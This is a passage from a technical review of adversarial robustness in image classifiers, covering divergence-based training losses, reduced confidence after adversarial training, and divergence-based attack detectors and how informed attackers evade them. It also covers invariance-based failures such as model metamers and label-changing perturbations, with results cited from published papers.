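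Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, add a smoother weighting, which raises each weight to the power 0.4. On the misclassified cat, that cuts the ratio between the dog–truck and cat–dog weights from 50 to about 5 without any class average. Their CIFAR-100 results under AutoAttack show how much each change contributes:

| Loss | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
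|---|---|---|
| KL, as in an improved TRADES | 62.87 | 30.29 |
| Squared part updates both images | 62.69 | 30.42 |
| Also smoother weights, from each image | 64.15 | 31.70 |
| Also smoother weights, from class averages | 65.76 | 31.91 |

Smoothing accounts for most of the gain in robustness. Class averages add only 0.2 points of robust accuracy, but 1.6 points of clean accuracy. The clean gain is uncertain, because another table in the 2023 paper gives 63.40 per cent clean accuracy for what looks like the same model. The method in that paper also flattens the outputs with a temperature before averaging them. Raising the temperature from 1 to 4 lifted clean accuracy from 59.99 to 65.76 per cent and robust accuracy by about half a point, which again suggests that flat weights matter more than averaged ones.

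Extra training data improves robustness far more than switching between these losses does. On CIFAR-10, the decoupled loss reached 67.75 per cent robust accuracy with 20 million generated images, compared with 57.09 per cent without them on a somewhat different network. Plain KL reached 67.31 per cent with the same generated data.

Both papers claim new best results on RobustBench. A score of 67.75 is well above the average for the leaderboard models that Bunzel collected in 2026, but more than seven points below the best. Leaderboard entries differ in network size and training data as well as in the loss, so the ranking is weak evidence for which divergence to train with.

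### How hard the search is

How well a penalty on output divergence works depends on the perturbed images used in training. Zhang and colleagues retrained a model with an earlier regularization method that perturbs images with random Gaussian noise. The model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.64 per cent on clean images and 0.15 per cent under PGD. Training for stability under random noise therefore gave almost no protection against an attack that searches for perturbations that cause errors.

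Adversarial logit pairing, a defence from 2018, searches harder than that but aims the search elsewhere. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the method runs an iterative attack that raises the loss on the true label. It then trains on the clean and attacked images together, with a penalty on the distance between their outputs:

$$\alpha L(x',y) + (1-\alpha)L(x,y) + \beta\,\big\|f(x)-f(x')\big\|_2$$

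Here f(x) is the vector of logits and x′ is the attacked image. TRADES searches for the image that maximizes its penalty, while logit pairing penalizes the distance at an image selected by a different criterion. Shrinking all the logits also reduces the logit-pairing penalty, without making any image harder to attack.

In 2018, Engstrom et al. and Mosbach et al. re-examined logit pairing and disputed its robustness. In *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024), Fakorede, Atsague and Tian report the general criticism that the apparent robustness of logit regularization methods may come from gradients that mislead the attack.

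The TRADES results show how much the test matters even for a sound defence:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, β = 1 (%) | Robust accuracy, β = 6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.14 | 56.61 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 48.90 | 56.43 |
| DeepFool | 59.10 | 61.38 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 84.03 | 81.24 |
| L-BFGS | 84.41 | 81.58 |

Under the last two attacks, as run here, both networks look almost as accurate as on clean images, and the less robust one scores higher. Running PGD for fifty times as many steps lowers the scores by only 0.2 points, but AutoAttack lowers them further. On CIFAR-100, the improved TRADES network in the 2023 paper by Cui and colleagues scored 35.84 per cent under 20 steps of PGD and 30.29 under AutoAttack. TRADES thus keeps most of its measured robustness under better attacks. It also held up against other people's attacks in a 2018 competition with about 2,000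 submissions, where Zhang and colleagues took first place.

### Lower confidence

Networks trained this way are also less confident, partly because of the penalty. For the clean cat and the weak attack, the KL gradient on the clean logits is (0.211, −0.183, −0.028). Gradient descent moves the logits against this gradient, so the penalty lowers the cat logit on the clean image while raising it on the attacked one. The cross-entropy term raises the clean cat logit, but its gradient there is only −0.10, and at β = 6 the penalty is more than ten times as strong.

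Halving every logit in the example lowers the TRADES loss at β = 6 from 2.86 to 1.31 but doesn't change any predicted label, so the model is no more robust.

In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) compared the outputs of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 after standard training (94.5 per cent clean accuracy, zero robust accuracy) and adversarial training (74.0 and 41.5 per cent). The adversarially trained networks had much lower top logits. The gap between their top two logits was most often close to zero and seldom exceeded 5, which would make the top class about 150 times as probable as the runner-up. These results agree with earlier work cited in the paper, and with the drop in confidence that Goodfellow and colleagues saw in wrong answers after adversarial training.

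Within an adversarially trained network, however, images with large gaps were the most likely to withstand an attack, so low confidence on a particular image is not a sign of safety. Confidence also depends on when training stops. Late in training, the top logits on training images became high on average, while those on test images stayed mostly low.

The networks differ in more than scale. Seguin and colleagues ranked the test images of each class by confidence and found that 11.8 per cent of images had ranks under standard and adversarial training that differed by more than half the possible maximum. The figure was about 1.1 per cent between two adversarially trained networks. Klabunde and colleagues later found more mixed results on agreement between robust networks.

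For a given image, the two kinds of network also often rank the wrong classes differently. Seguin and colleagues traced this to greater variation in adversarially trained networks' outputs between images of the same class, not to a difference in average logits. A geometric centroid, the softmax of the average logits, would therefore not show the difference.

This order seems to account for some of the robustness. A new network trained to copy an adversarially trained network's logits on clean images alone became fairly robust. Small changes to the copied logits, such as shuffling or averaging those of the less likely classes, weakened the effect and could remove it. Making a network less confident is therefore unlikely to be enough on its own.

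For anyone comparing a standard network with an adversarially trained one, lower confidence is a confounder. It shrinks the divergence between clean and attacked outputs, and the distance between class centroids as well. The size of the effect is easy to work out when the logits halve and nothing else changes, taking (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and (0.08, 0.90, 0.02) as the cat and dog centroids:

| Comparison | Original logits | Halved logits |
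|---|---|---|
| KL, clean cat to weak attack | 0.459 | 0.157 |
| KL, clean cat to strong attack | 3.240 | 0.981 |
| JS distance, clean cat to weak attack | 0.355 | 0.200 |
| JS distance, cat centroid to dog centroid | 0.634 | 0.372 |
| Weak-attack distance divided by centroid distance | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Readers might conclude that the second network was three times as robust if they saw only the KL values, or that it confused cats with dogs if they saw only the centroids. Dividing by the distance between classes, as Crawford and colleagues do, removes most of the effect for the weak attack. For the strong attack the ratio rises from 1.11 to 1.23, so the correction is only approximate. It also corrects only for scale, but adversarial training also changes which images a network is confident about and which wrong classes it favours.

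## Can a divergence reveal that an input has been attacked?

A divergence can reveal many attacks by people who didn't know about the detector, but attackers who did know have usually evaded such detectors, often by changing the image only slightly more.

Without the clean original, someone running a classifier can instead compare an image's output with the uniform distribution, the output for an altered copy of the image, the average output for a class, or statistics collected in advance from clean images. A detector turns the comparison into a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of attacked inputs that cause an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that do. Designers usually set the threshold to give a chosen false-alarm rate, which requires only clean images.

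### False alarms

Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector has a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. In a million inputs there are 1,000 attacks, of which it catches 950. The 999,000 clean inputs cause 49,950 false alarms. Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms are real, or about 2 per cent. In general, if a is the share of inputs that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

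$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{a\,d}{a\,d+(1-a)\,f}$$

Catching every attack would barely change the share of alarms that are real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent would raise that share to 8.7 per cent, and the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1 per cent before half the alarms were real.

Alarms can still be useful when counted over many inputs. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, point out that an online service could use alarms to identify malicious clients, because an attacker may need many attempts. At the same rates, 100 ordinary inputs from one client would cause about 5 alarms, while 100 attacked inputs would cause about 95. But an attacker who has a copy of the model can prepare the attack privately and submit only the finished image.

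### Distance from the uniform distribution

The simplest comparison needs no other image. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, measure the KL divergence from an output p to the uniform distribution u, which gives every class the same probability:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u) = \log K - H(p)$$

Since log K is fixed, this score depends only on the output's entropy. Some attacks stop once the wrong class has a probability of about 50 per cent. Hendrycks and Gimpel argue that such attacks are easy to spot, because networks are usually more confident than that on clean images.

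In the running example, the clean cat image scores 0.72 and the weak attack 0.24, so a detector that flags low scores could catch the weak attack. The strong attack scores 0.94, higher than the clean image, and would pass. Flagging unusually high scores too would also flag very clear photographs that are clean.

Hendrycks and Gimpel don't report a detection rate for this score. They tested instead whether an attack could give an image a typical score. Using CIFAR-10 images that the network classified correctly, they measured the mean and standard deviation of the clean scores, then required each attack to stay within a set distance of the mean:

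| Allowed distance from the clean mean | Average ℓ₂ length of the change | Largest change to one value | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.43 | 0.081 | 100% |
| 1 standard deviation | 1.38 | 0.103 | 83% |
| ½ standard deviation | 1.08 | 0.101 | 63% |
| ¼ standard deviation | 2.82 | 0.153 | 70% |

Matching the clean range made the changes 2.5 to 6.6 times as large, and some attacks failed. Hendrycks and Gimpel conclude that attackers can evade the detector, but only by degrading the image. The changes don't grow steadily as the range narrows, so part of the variation in their size may be chance.

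The changes made under the restriction are also modest by the standards of later work. The usual budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ₂ length of up to 1.74, which is more than the average in two of the three restricted cases. The largest single changes exceed 8/255 (0.031), but they did so even without a restriction.

### An altered copy of the same image

A defender who could undo the attacker's change could compare the attacked output with the clean one directly. Several detectors approximate this by altering the image slightly and measuring how much the output changes. This works if the alteration disrupts the attack but leaves the outputs for clean images mostly unchanged.

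Xu and colleagues call their alterations feature squeezing. One rounds each colour value to fewer levels, and another smooths neighbouring pixels. Rounding to 3 bits leaves eight levels about 36 steps apart on the 0-to-255 scale. If the values are spread evenly, a change of 8 steps leaves roughly 78 per cent of them at the same level. Rounding to 1 bit suits MNIST especially well because most of its pixels are nearly black or white, so the rounding removes small changes.

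The score is the L1 distance between the classifier's outputs before and after squeezing, which is twice the total variation distance. The weak attack would score 0.90 and the strong one 1.78 if squeezing restored the clean output exactly, but both would score close to zero if squeezing left the attack intact. A detector that combined several squeezers caught 98 per cent of attacks on MNIST and 85 per cent on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with about 5 per cent false alarms. The tests covered eleven attacks, all made without knowledge of the defence.

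In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) train an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, on clean images only. It should therefore reproduce a clean image closely but remove some of an attacker's change. Their detector measures the JS divergence between the classifier's outputs for the image and for its reconstruction.

Saturation is a problem for this score, so Meng and Chen raise the temperature. The reason is easiest to see with two classes. Suppose an attacked image has a logit gap of 20, and its reconstruction has a gap of 12. Both outputs are almost certain of the same class, and a clean image with small logits can easily score higher:

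| Image | Logit gap before and after reconstruction | JS divergence, T = 1 | JS divergence, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident attack | 20, then 12 | 0.000002 | 0.011 |
| Uncertain clean image | 2, then 1.2 | 0.011 | 0.0002 |

At T = 1, any threshold that catches this attack also flags the clean image, but at T = 10 a threshold can catch the attack without flagging the clean image. In their tests, Meng and Chen found that high temperatures work better against confident attacks and low temperatures against less confident ones. They used two JS detectors on CIFAR-10, with temperatures of 10 and 40, and set each threshold to allow 1 per cent false alarms on validation images.

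The full MagNet system also checks how closely the autoencoder reproduces the pixels. If no detector flags the image, the classifier labels the reconstruction instead of the original. On CIFAR-10, the system either flagged or correctly labelled 76.3 to 100 per cent of attacked images, depending on the attack. These figures are for the whole system, so they aren't detection rates for the JS divergence. The system lowered accuracy on clean images from 90.6 to 86.8 per cent.

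Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, need no second network. They flip the image left to right and compute

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x)\,\|\,P(\text{flipped } x)\big)$$

They tested this on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 5,000 ImageNet images, using the Carlini–Wagner attack without a chosen target class. The AUROC, the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, was 0.94 and 0.98 for two CIFAR-10 networks and 0.97 for ImageNet. Zooming in by 5 per cent worked about as well as flipping. In a separate ImageNet test with chosen target classes, only 2 per cent of attacks went undetected at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

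The flip test also remained effective against attacks designed to produce more confident wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a detector based on the maximum probability did no better than chance against these attacks, because the attacked outputs no longer looked uncertain.

An image can also get a high score without having been attacked. The score measures how unstable the classifier's output is, and an unusual photograph can make that output unstable. Bahat and colleagues use the same score to detect the classifier's ordinary mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.85 on ImageNet.

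Some attacks are also too stable for the test to catch. Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped and recoloured ordinary PGD examples, which nearly always kept the attacker's label. The KL divergence could still rise when the label stays the same, but this result is a reason not to rely on results from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that works. Bahat and colleagues say they also tried PGD and found it easier to detect, but they omit the details.

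### The average output of a class

In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) try to detect attacks by comparing each output distribution with the average for its predicted class. They study generative classifiers, which model what images of each class look like and choose the class that best explains the image. The detector needs only output probabilities, so it also works with ordinary (discriminative) classifiers.

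For each class c, they take all training images whose true label is c and average the network's outputs arithmetically. Call this average $m_c$. They then compute the divergence from $m_c$ to each of those outputs, and record the mean $\bar d_c$ and standard deviation $s_c$. A new image with output p and predicted class c causes an alarm if

$$\mathrm{KL}(m_c\,\|\,p) > \bar d_c + \alpha\, s_c$$

They choose α to give a 5 per cent false-alarm rate on clean training images. The rate is probably higher on new images, which the network fits less closely.

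KL matching puts the output first in the divergence, so an output that gives cat a probability of 1 scores only 0.232 against the cat average of (0.793, 0.180, 0.027). Putting the class average first makes the detector much more sensitive to overconfidence. An output that gives dog and truck a probability of one in a million each then scores 2.27, and the score has no upper limit.

Comparing an output with the average for its predicted class doesn't help if the attacked output looks normal for the wrong class. Suppose the dog average mirrors the cat average, at (0.180, 0.793, 0.027). The weak attack scores 0.18 and the strong one 0.26 against the dog average, while the clean photograph of a very clear cat scores 0.38 against the cat average. If both classes have the same threshold, any threshold that accepts the clean photograph also accepts both attacks.

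Li and colleagues tested the detector on MNIST and on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with only aeroplanes and frogs. These are the percentages of successful PGD attacks caught for three of their classifiers, with the perturbation budget on a pixel scale of 0 to 1:

| Classifier | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | MNIST, 0.5 | CIFAR, 0.02 | CIFAR, 0.05 | CIFAR, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with random dropout | 92.1 | 88.7 | 0.2 | 59.4 | 55.7 | 98.9 |
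| Discriminative (DFX) | 92.8 | 13.3 | 42.8 | 64.7 | 69.6 | 100.0 |
| Generative (GBZ) | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 39.3 | 40.2 | 33.2 |

At the two CIFAR budgets on either side of the usual 8/255 (about 0.031), detection rates ranged from 33 to 70 per cent across all eight classifiers. Detection was much better on MNIST at small budgets, but it fell sharply at larger ones for two of the classifiers shown. The drop probably occurred because clean MNIST outputs are already close to certain, so a very confident wrong answer looks normal. On the two CIFAR-10 classes, the same confidence may have been unusual enough to be detected.

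The paper's text reports detection rates above 95 per cent for Carlini–Wagner attacks on MNIST for every classifier and setting, but its tables show rates from 85.3 to 100 per cent.

### A reference population

In *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison*, Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas (2025) apply a divergence to features from the layer just before the softmax, rather than to the softmax outputs. They first average these features over a group of images and normalize the result. Their method also needs two networks, an ordinary one and a copy retrained on compressed images, because compression removes some of an attacker's change.

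Before deployment, they build a statistical profile of each class from clean images:

1. Draw two samples of N images from the class and divide each into small groups.
2. Measure the symmetrised KL divergence (the average of the two directions) between the average features of each group and those of the other sample as a whole. This gives two sets of divergences.
3. Compare the two sets with a Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one set tend to be larger than those in the other. The p-value is low when the sets differ more than chance would usually produce.
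4. Repeat the process 50 times and keep the 50 p-values as the profile.

A single new image isn't enough to form a sample, so the method adds N − 1 copies of it, each with different random noise. It compares this set with the profile of every class to get one distance per class, then does the same with the second network. The final score is the Euclidean distance between the two lists of distances, so it measures how much the image's resemblance to each class differs between the networks.

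The method therefore needs only one image from the user, but it runs N versions of it through each network, and the paper doesn't specify N. The profiles for CIFAR-10 also require 10,000 training images in advance.

Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas report detection rates of 97 to 100 per cent for seven attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 50-class set of ImageNet images. For comparison, they list published results for feature squeezing on CIFAR-10, which range from 20.8 per cent for the one-step gradient attack to 98.1 per cent for Carlini–Wagner.

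The paper sets each threshold so that none of the clean images causes an alarm, so the lack of false alarms is not an independent result. It is still informative, because if a threshold lies above the scores of 10,000 clean images, a new image from the same source has at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding it. Images from a different camera or with different compression could behave quite differently, and the paper doesn't test this.

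The method also seems to detect altered images whether or not the attack works. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network still classified 62.72 per cent of images correctly under the one-step attack, yet the detector flagged all of them. This is useful for finding attackers, but harmless alterations might also cause alarms. The results also deserve some caution because the paper's text gives the ordinary network's clean accuracy as 91.39 per cent, while a table gives it as 85.63 per cent.

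### Attackers who know about the detector

All the detection rates so far are for attackers who ignored the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector looks for an image that the classifier mislabels and that scores below the detector's threshold.

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten published detectors in this way. According to Bahat and colleagues, most worked well against uninformed attackers but were easily fooled by informed ones. Detectors that used a second neural network did worst. Only one detector forced attackers to make somewhat visible changes to the image, and only on MNIST. It measured how much the network's output varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off.

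One of the methods they defeated looked for unusual variation in the directions along which clean images vary least. Hendrycks and Gimpel had preferred it to their softmax score, and had failed to evade it themselves on every MNIST digit and on 92 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. A designer's failure to beat their own detector is therefore weak evidence that others will fail. Hendrycks and Gimpel also suggested combining several imperfect detectors. Feature squeezing already combines several squeezers, but *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) found that stronger settings of existing attacks readily got past the combined detector with little visible change.

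Bahat and colleagues ran a more informative test than most. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector, including its temperature, and measured both how often attacks got past and how much they had to change the image. Every attack aimed at a chosen wrong class on ImageNet, and the detector allowed 1 per cent false alarms. Distortion is on a scale of 0 to 255:

| Alteration used by the detector | Temperature | Attacks that got past | Average distortion | Largest change |
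|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip, attacker uninformed | 1 | 2% | 0.75 | 12.4 |
| Flip | 1 | 100% | 1.64 | 18.5 |
| Slight zoom | 1 | 97% | 1.71 | 20.2 |
| Half-pixel shift | 1 | 93% | 1.20 | 16.3 |
| Flip | 0.12 | 53% | 7.54 | 51.5 |
| Slight zoom | 0.16 | 55% | 6.84 | 47.5 |
| Half-pixel shift | 0.15 | 84% | 4.17 | 31.8 |

At a temperature of 1, the detector was almost useless against informed attackers, and the extra distortion needed to evade it was too small to see. Lowering the temperature blocked nearly half the attacks on the flip and zoom detectors, and the attacks that succeeded needed visible changes. Bahat and colleagues say this is because a low temperature makes the divergence depend on only the few highest-ranked classes.

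It could also be another case of saturation. A temperature of 0.12 makes the logits about eight times larger, so a gradient-based attack might stall even though images that evade the detector exist, as PGD did with defensive distillation. One check would be to count how many of the images that evade the detector at a temperature of 1 also evade it at 0.12, but the paper doesn't report this.

The protection was also weaker when the attacker would accept any wrong label. The attacker could then get past the detector with an average distortion of 1.4, which isn't easy to see. Bahat and colleagues consider such attacks less interesting on ImageNet, where many classes are similar breeds of dog. That is reasonable if the classifier confuses two terriers, but a defender can't assume that every mistake will be so harmless.

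Li and colleagues also tested an attack that took their KL detector into account. On MNIST at a budget of 0.2, it did not reduce the detection rate, which stayed between 91 and 94 per cent for three classifiers. Classification accuracy under attack rose by 10 to 19 points, because the attacker was trying to fool the classifier and evade the detector at once. The researchers concluded that such an attacker could not defeat both.

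Tramèr and his co-authors overturned that conclusion in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), where they got past this defence and several others whose designers had also tried to test them against informed attackers. The designers' attacks were often too weak, so a high detection rate mostly reflected a poor search for inputs that evade detection. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas report no results against informed attackers for their October 2025 method.

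### Is detection easier than classification?

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) shows that any detector that works against informed attackers at a budget of ε implies that there is a classifier that is robust at half that budget. Detection is therefore closer in difficulty to robust classification than it seems, even though a detector doesn't have to recover the right label.

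Say that a detector and its classifier succeed on a clean image if they meet two conditions. They have to accept the clean image and label it correctly. For every altered version within ε, they have to either raise an alarm or still give the right label. Now build a new classifier as follows:

1. Take an image that an attacker may have changed by up to ε/2.
2. Search every image within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts.
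3. Return the label of that image.

The search always finds an image that the detector accepts, because the clean original is accepted and lies within ε/2 of the input. If the search finds a different image, that image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, by the triangle inequality. Since the detector accepts it, its label must be correct. The new classifier is therefore correct on every image where the detector and classifier succeed, under any perturbation of size up to ε/2.

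This classifier is impractical because searching all those images would take far too long, but the argument is useful for checking claims about detectors. Suppose someone claims that a CIFAR-10 detector succeeds in this sense on 85 per cent of images at a budget of 16/255. This would imply a classifier with at least 85 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255, nearly ten points above the best model in Bunzel's collection. The claim could still be true, since that classifier would have unlimited computing time and the leaderboard models don't, but it is more likely that the detector's designers had not found the attacks that beat it.

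The argument doesn't apply to detection rates against uninformed attackers, because those rates cover only the images that a particular attack produces, not every image within the budget.

### Attackers with limited knowledge

Some defenders reply that full knowledge is too demanding an assumption. Meng and Chen concede that MagNet performs much worse when the attacker knows its parameters, and argue that any imperfect classifier would have the same problem. They propose defending against an attacker who knows the design and training data but not the exact parameters. They compare this to cryptography, where a cipher can be public as long as the key is secret.

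To test this, they trained eight autoencoders on CIFAR-10, penalising them for being too similar, and picked one at random for each test. They removed the detectors and used only the reconstructions, so the results don't directly test the JS divergence. When an attack was designed for the autoencoder in use, accuracy was almost zero. With any other autoencoder it was above 90 per cent, and with a random choice it was about 81 per cent.

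The 81 per cent accuracy follows almost entirely from the attacker's odds of guessing the right autoencoder. The attacker prepares for one of the eight, so the defence fails about an eighth of the time. It is about 93 per cent accurate the rest of the time, and seven eighths of 93 is about 81. Unlike someone guessing a cryptographic key, however, an attacker might find one image that works against all eight autoencoders. Meng and Chen expect this to get harder as the number and variety of autoencoders increase, but they tested only attacks designed for a single autoencoder.

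## Can inputs with the same output distribution still differ in what matters?

Two inputs can show objects of different classes even when the divergence between their output distributions is zero, which means only that the classifier assigns them the same class probabilities. The classifier should do this for two ordinary photographs of cats, but if one input shows a cat and the other a dog, its prediction is wrong for at least one of them, and the error can't be detected from the divergence.

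Different inputs with the same output distribution are easy to find, because fixing a CIFAR-10 classifier's output around a typical image removes only nine of the image's 3,072 degrees of freedom.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied a looser condition, the set of images to which a network gives one class with a probability above 0.9. They started from random noise, changed it by gradient ascent until the probability passed 0.9, and measured how widely the finished images varied:

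$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the images along their j-th principal direction. The ratio is 1 if the images all lie on one line and 3,072 if they vary equally in every direction. It was about 3,060 for an undefended network, about 250 for the most robust networks, and about 10 for real photographs of a class. Most of the finished images look like noise, although a few from the most robust networks show a recognisable horse, dog or deer.

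The figure of 3,060 is partly a result of the method. The starting images are random noise, which already varies equally in all 3,072 directions, and a fragile network needs only a small change to reach 0.9, so the finished images stay close to where they started. The figure is good evidence that images with a confident cat output lie close to almost any starting point, but weaker evidence about how many such images there are.

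### Same output, different class

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built images that share all 1,000 ImageNet probabilities but show quite different things. They used an invertible network F, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing any information. The first numbers on the list are the logits, $z_s$, and the classifier ignores the rest, $z_n$. One can therefore take the logits from image A and the ignored numbers from image B, and run the network backwards:

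$$x_{\text{new}} = F^{-1}\big(z_s(A),\, z_n(B)\big)$$

The new image has exactly A's output, so every divergence between their output distributions is zero, but in the examples from MNIST and ImageNet it looked like B. The network was about as accurate as a ResNet-18, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5 per cent against 30.4. A ResNet-152 could not be run backwards, so the attack on it involved searching for an image whose logits came close to those of another. This produced the same failure, even though the logits matched only approximately.

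Suppose A is the clean cat and B is a dog with output (0.08, 0.90, 0.02). The new image looks like the dog but has the output (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). Its KL divergence is zero from the cat and 1.98 from the dog. As Jacobsen and colleagues point out, the same image can be an ordinary adversarial example when one starts from the dog and an invariance-based one when one starts from the cat. The mistake shows up in the divergence only if one compares the image with the dog.

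They attribute this excessive invariance to the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for using enough information to predict the label but not for using the rest. To test this, they added one pixel to each MNIST digit, in a position that indicated the class. Networks trained on these digits made no errors on them. Without the pixel, a ResNet misclassified 73.8 per cent of test digits and the invertible network 57.1 per cent.

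Their remedy trains a second classifier to predict the class from the ignored numbers, while the main network learns to prevent this. It reduced the error rate on the digits to 34.7 per cent. The paper claims an improvement of almost 38 percentage points, but that is relative to the ResNet. Compared with the same architecture without the remedy, the improvement is 22 points.

### Model metamers

In research on human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that a person can't tell apart. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated metamers for neural networks. They recorded a network's activations at one stage for a natural image, then started from white noise and adjusted it until its activations at that stage were nearly the same. Every later stage depends only on the matched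 one, so the output matches too. They kept a metamer only if its activations were far closer to the original image's than those of random pairs of natural images are to each other, and if the network gave the metamer and the original the same class.

People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. For all ten standard vision networks, people recognised fewer of the metamers made from later stages and were close to chance on those from the last stages, while the networks still classified the metamers as well as they did the originals. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, and so did speech networks, whose late-stage metamers sound like noise.

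A late metamer of a cat usually isn't a picture of anything, so the error is different from the one with the dog. No class is correct, and the network should refuse to answer. A camera is also unlikely to produce such an image by chance. But the metamers show that a network can give the same output as it does for a cat when the image contains nothing a person would recognize as a cat.

Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable, but training on random perturbations of the same size did not. People still could not reliably recognise metamers generated from the late layers of any network. More robust networks also did not clearly produce more recognisable metamers. The correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73 across 26 vision networks, but most of that came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained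 networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant (P = 0.099), though with so few networks a moderate link remains possible.

Feather and colleagues also found that when other networks could classify a network's metamers, people usually could too. This suggests that much of the problem is specific to each network, which is also why the $JS_\Delta$ score of Crawford and colleagues uses retrained copies. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) matched each metamer to several networks in turn. Late metamers made with four convolutional networks were recognisable, but those made with one network or with four standard vision transformers were not. Recognisability was judged by other classifiers and image-quality measures, so the finding still needs to be tested with people.

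*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies the method for finding such inputs to networks that take graphs as input. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches without gradients for images that differ as much as possible in a network's internal representation while one chosen unit, such as a class score, barely changes. Reversing the two goals produces adversarial examples, so the same procedure can search for both kinds of failure.

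### Small changes that alter the class

None of these experiments limited the size of the change, so they don't show that a robustness test could run into the problem. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, did impose a limit. For an image x with true label y, they define the smallest change that gives it a different true label:

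$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\big\{\|\delta\| : \text{people give } x+\delta \text{ a class other than } y\big\}$$

Suppose a classifier gives the same answer for every change to an image x up to a budget ε. If ε is larger than ε*(x), the size of the smallest change that alters the true class, the classifier must be wrong about the altered image. If ε is smaller, the classifier may still misclassify x after a change larger than ε that preserves its true class. Such changes exist because pixel distance doesn't match human judgement, so no single budget avoids both errors.

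To find images of the first kind, they took MNIST digits and looked for the closest training image of another class, after small rotations and shifts. They then moved each digit towards that image within a budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits, and a change counted as successful if at least 70 per cent agreed on a new label. Networks were then scored on images for which the most common human label had changed:

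| Change allowed | Automatic changes that succeeded | Undefended network agrees with people | Adversarially trained network agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small number of pixels, by any amount | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| 0.3 per pixel | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.4 per pixel | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The adversarially trained network was trained on changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and only the middle row is within that limit. In that row, the network's label never matched the one people gave. The image counts are small, since only 21 of the 100 automatic changes at 0.3 met the 70 per cent threshold. Changes made by hand succeeded more often, in 26 per cent of cases at 0.3 and 88 per cent at 0.4.

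A formal guarantee of robustness doesn't solve this problem. One published model comes with a proof that at least 87 per cent of test digits keep their correct label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On 100 automatically generated examples with changes up to that limit, the model gave the original label 96 per cent of the time but agreed with people on only 63 per cent. On the examples made by hand, it agreed with people on 12 per cent. The proof is correct, but it assumes the original label is still right even when the change has turned the digit into a different one.

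Tramèr and colleagues use a simple model to show how a network can ignore changes of class and still score well on test images. Two of the model's features matter here. The first, $x_1$, is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true class. The second, $x_2$, is 1 or −1. It is almost unrelated to the class in general, but agrees with it on about 95 per cent of the images in a tidied-up dataset. A classifier that uses only the sign of $x_2$ is about 95 per cent accurate on that dataset. Changing each feature by up to 0.99 cannot alter the classifier's output, even though changing $x_1$ by slightly more than 0.5 alters the true class. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of bright pixels may be a feature like $x_2$ for the digit 8 in MNIST.

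### What a small-divergence target rewards

A classifier may have to make this error to avoid a penalty on divergence. Suppose the perturbation budget around the clean cat image includes an image that people would call a dog. A classifier that correctly gives that image the output (0.08, 0.90, 0.02) has a maximum KL divergence of at least 1.98. With a weight of 6, the KL penalty in TRADES then adds at least 11.9 to the classifier's loss, and its maximum-KL score is at most 0.50. A classifier that gives every image in the budget the same probabilities, and so labels the dog "cat", has no penalty and an infinite score.

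The threshold for a change of label leads to the same conclusion. For the clean cat, this threshold is a KL divergence of 0.402. If training keeps the maximum divergence below it, the classifier is guaranteed to call the dog a cat.

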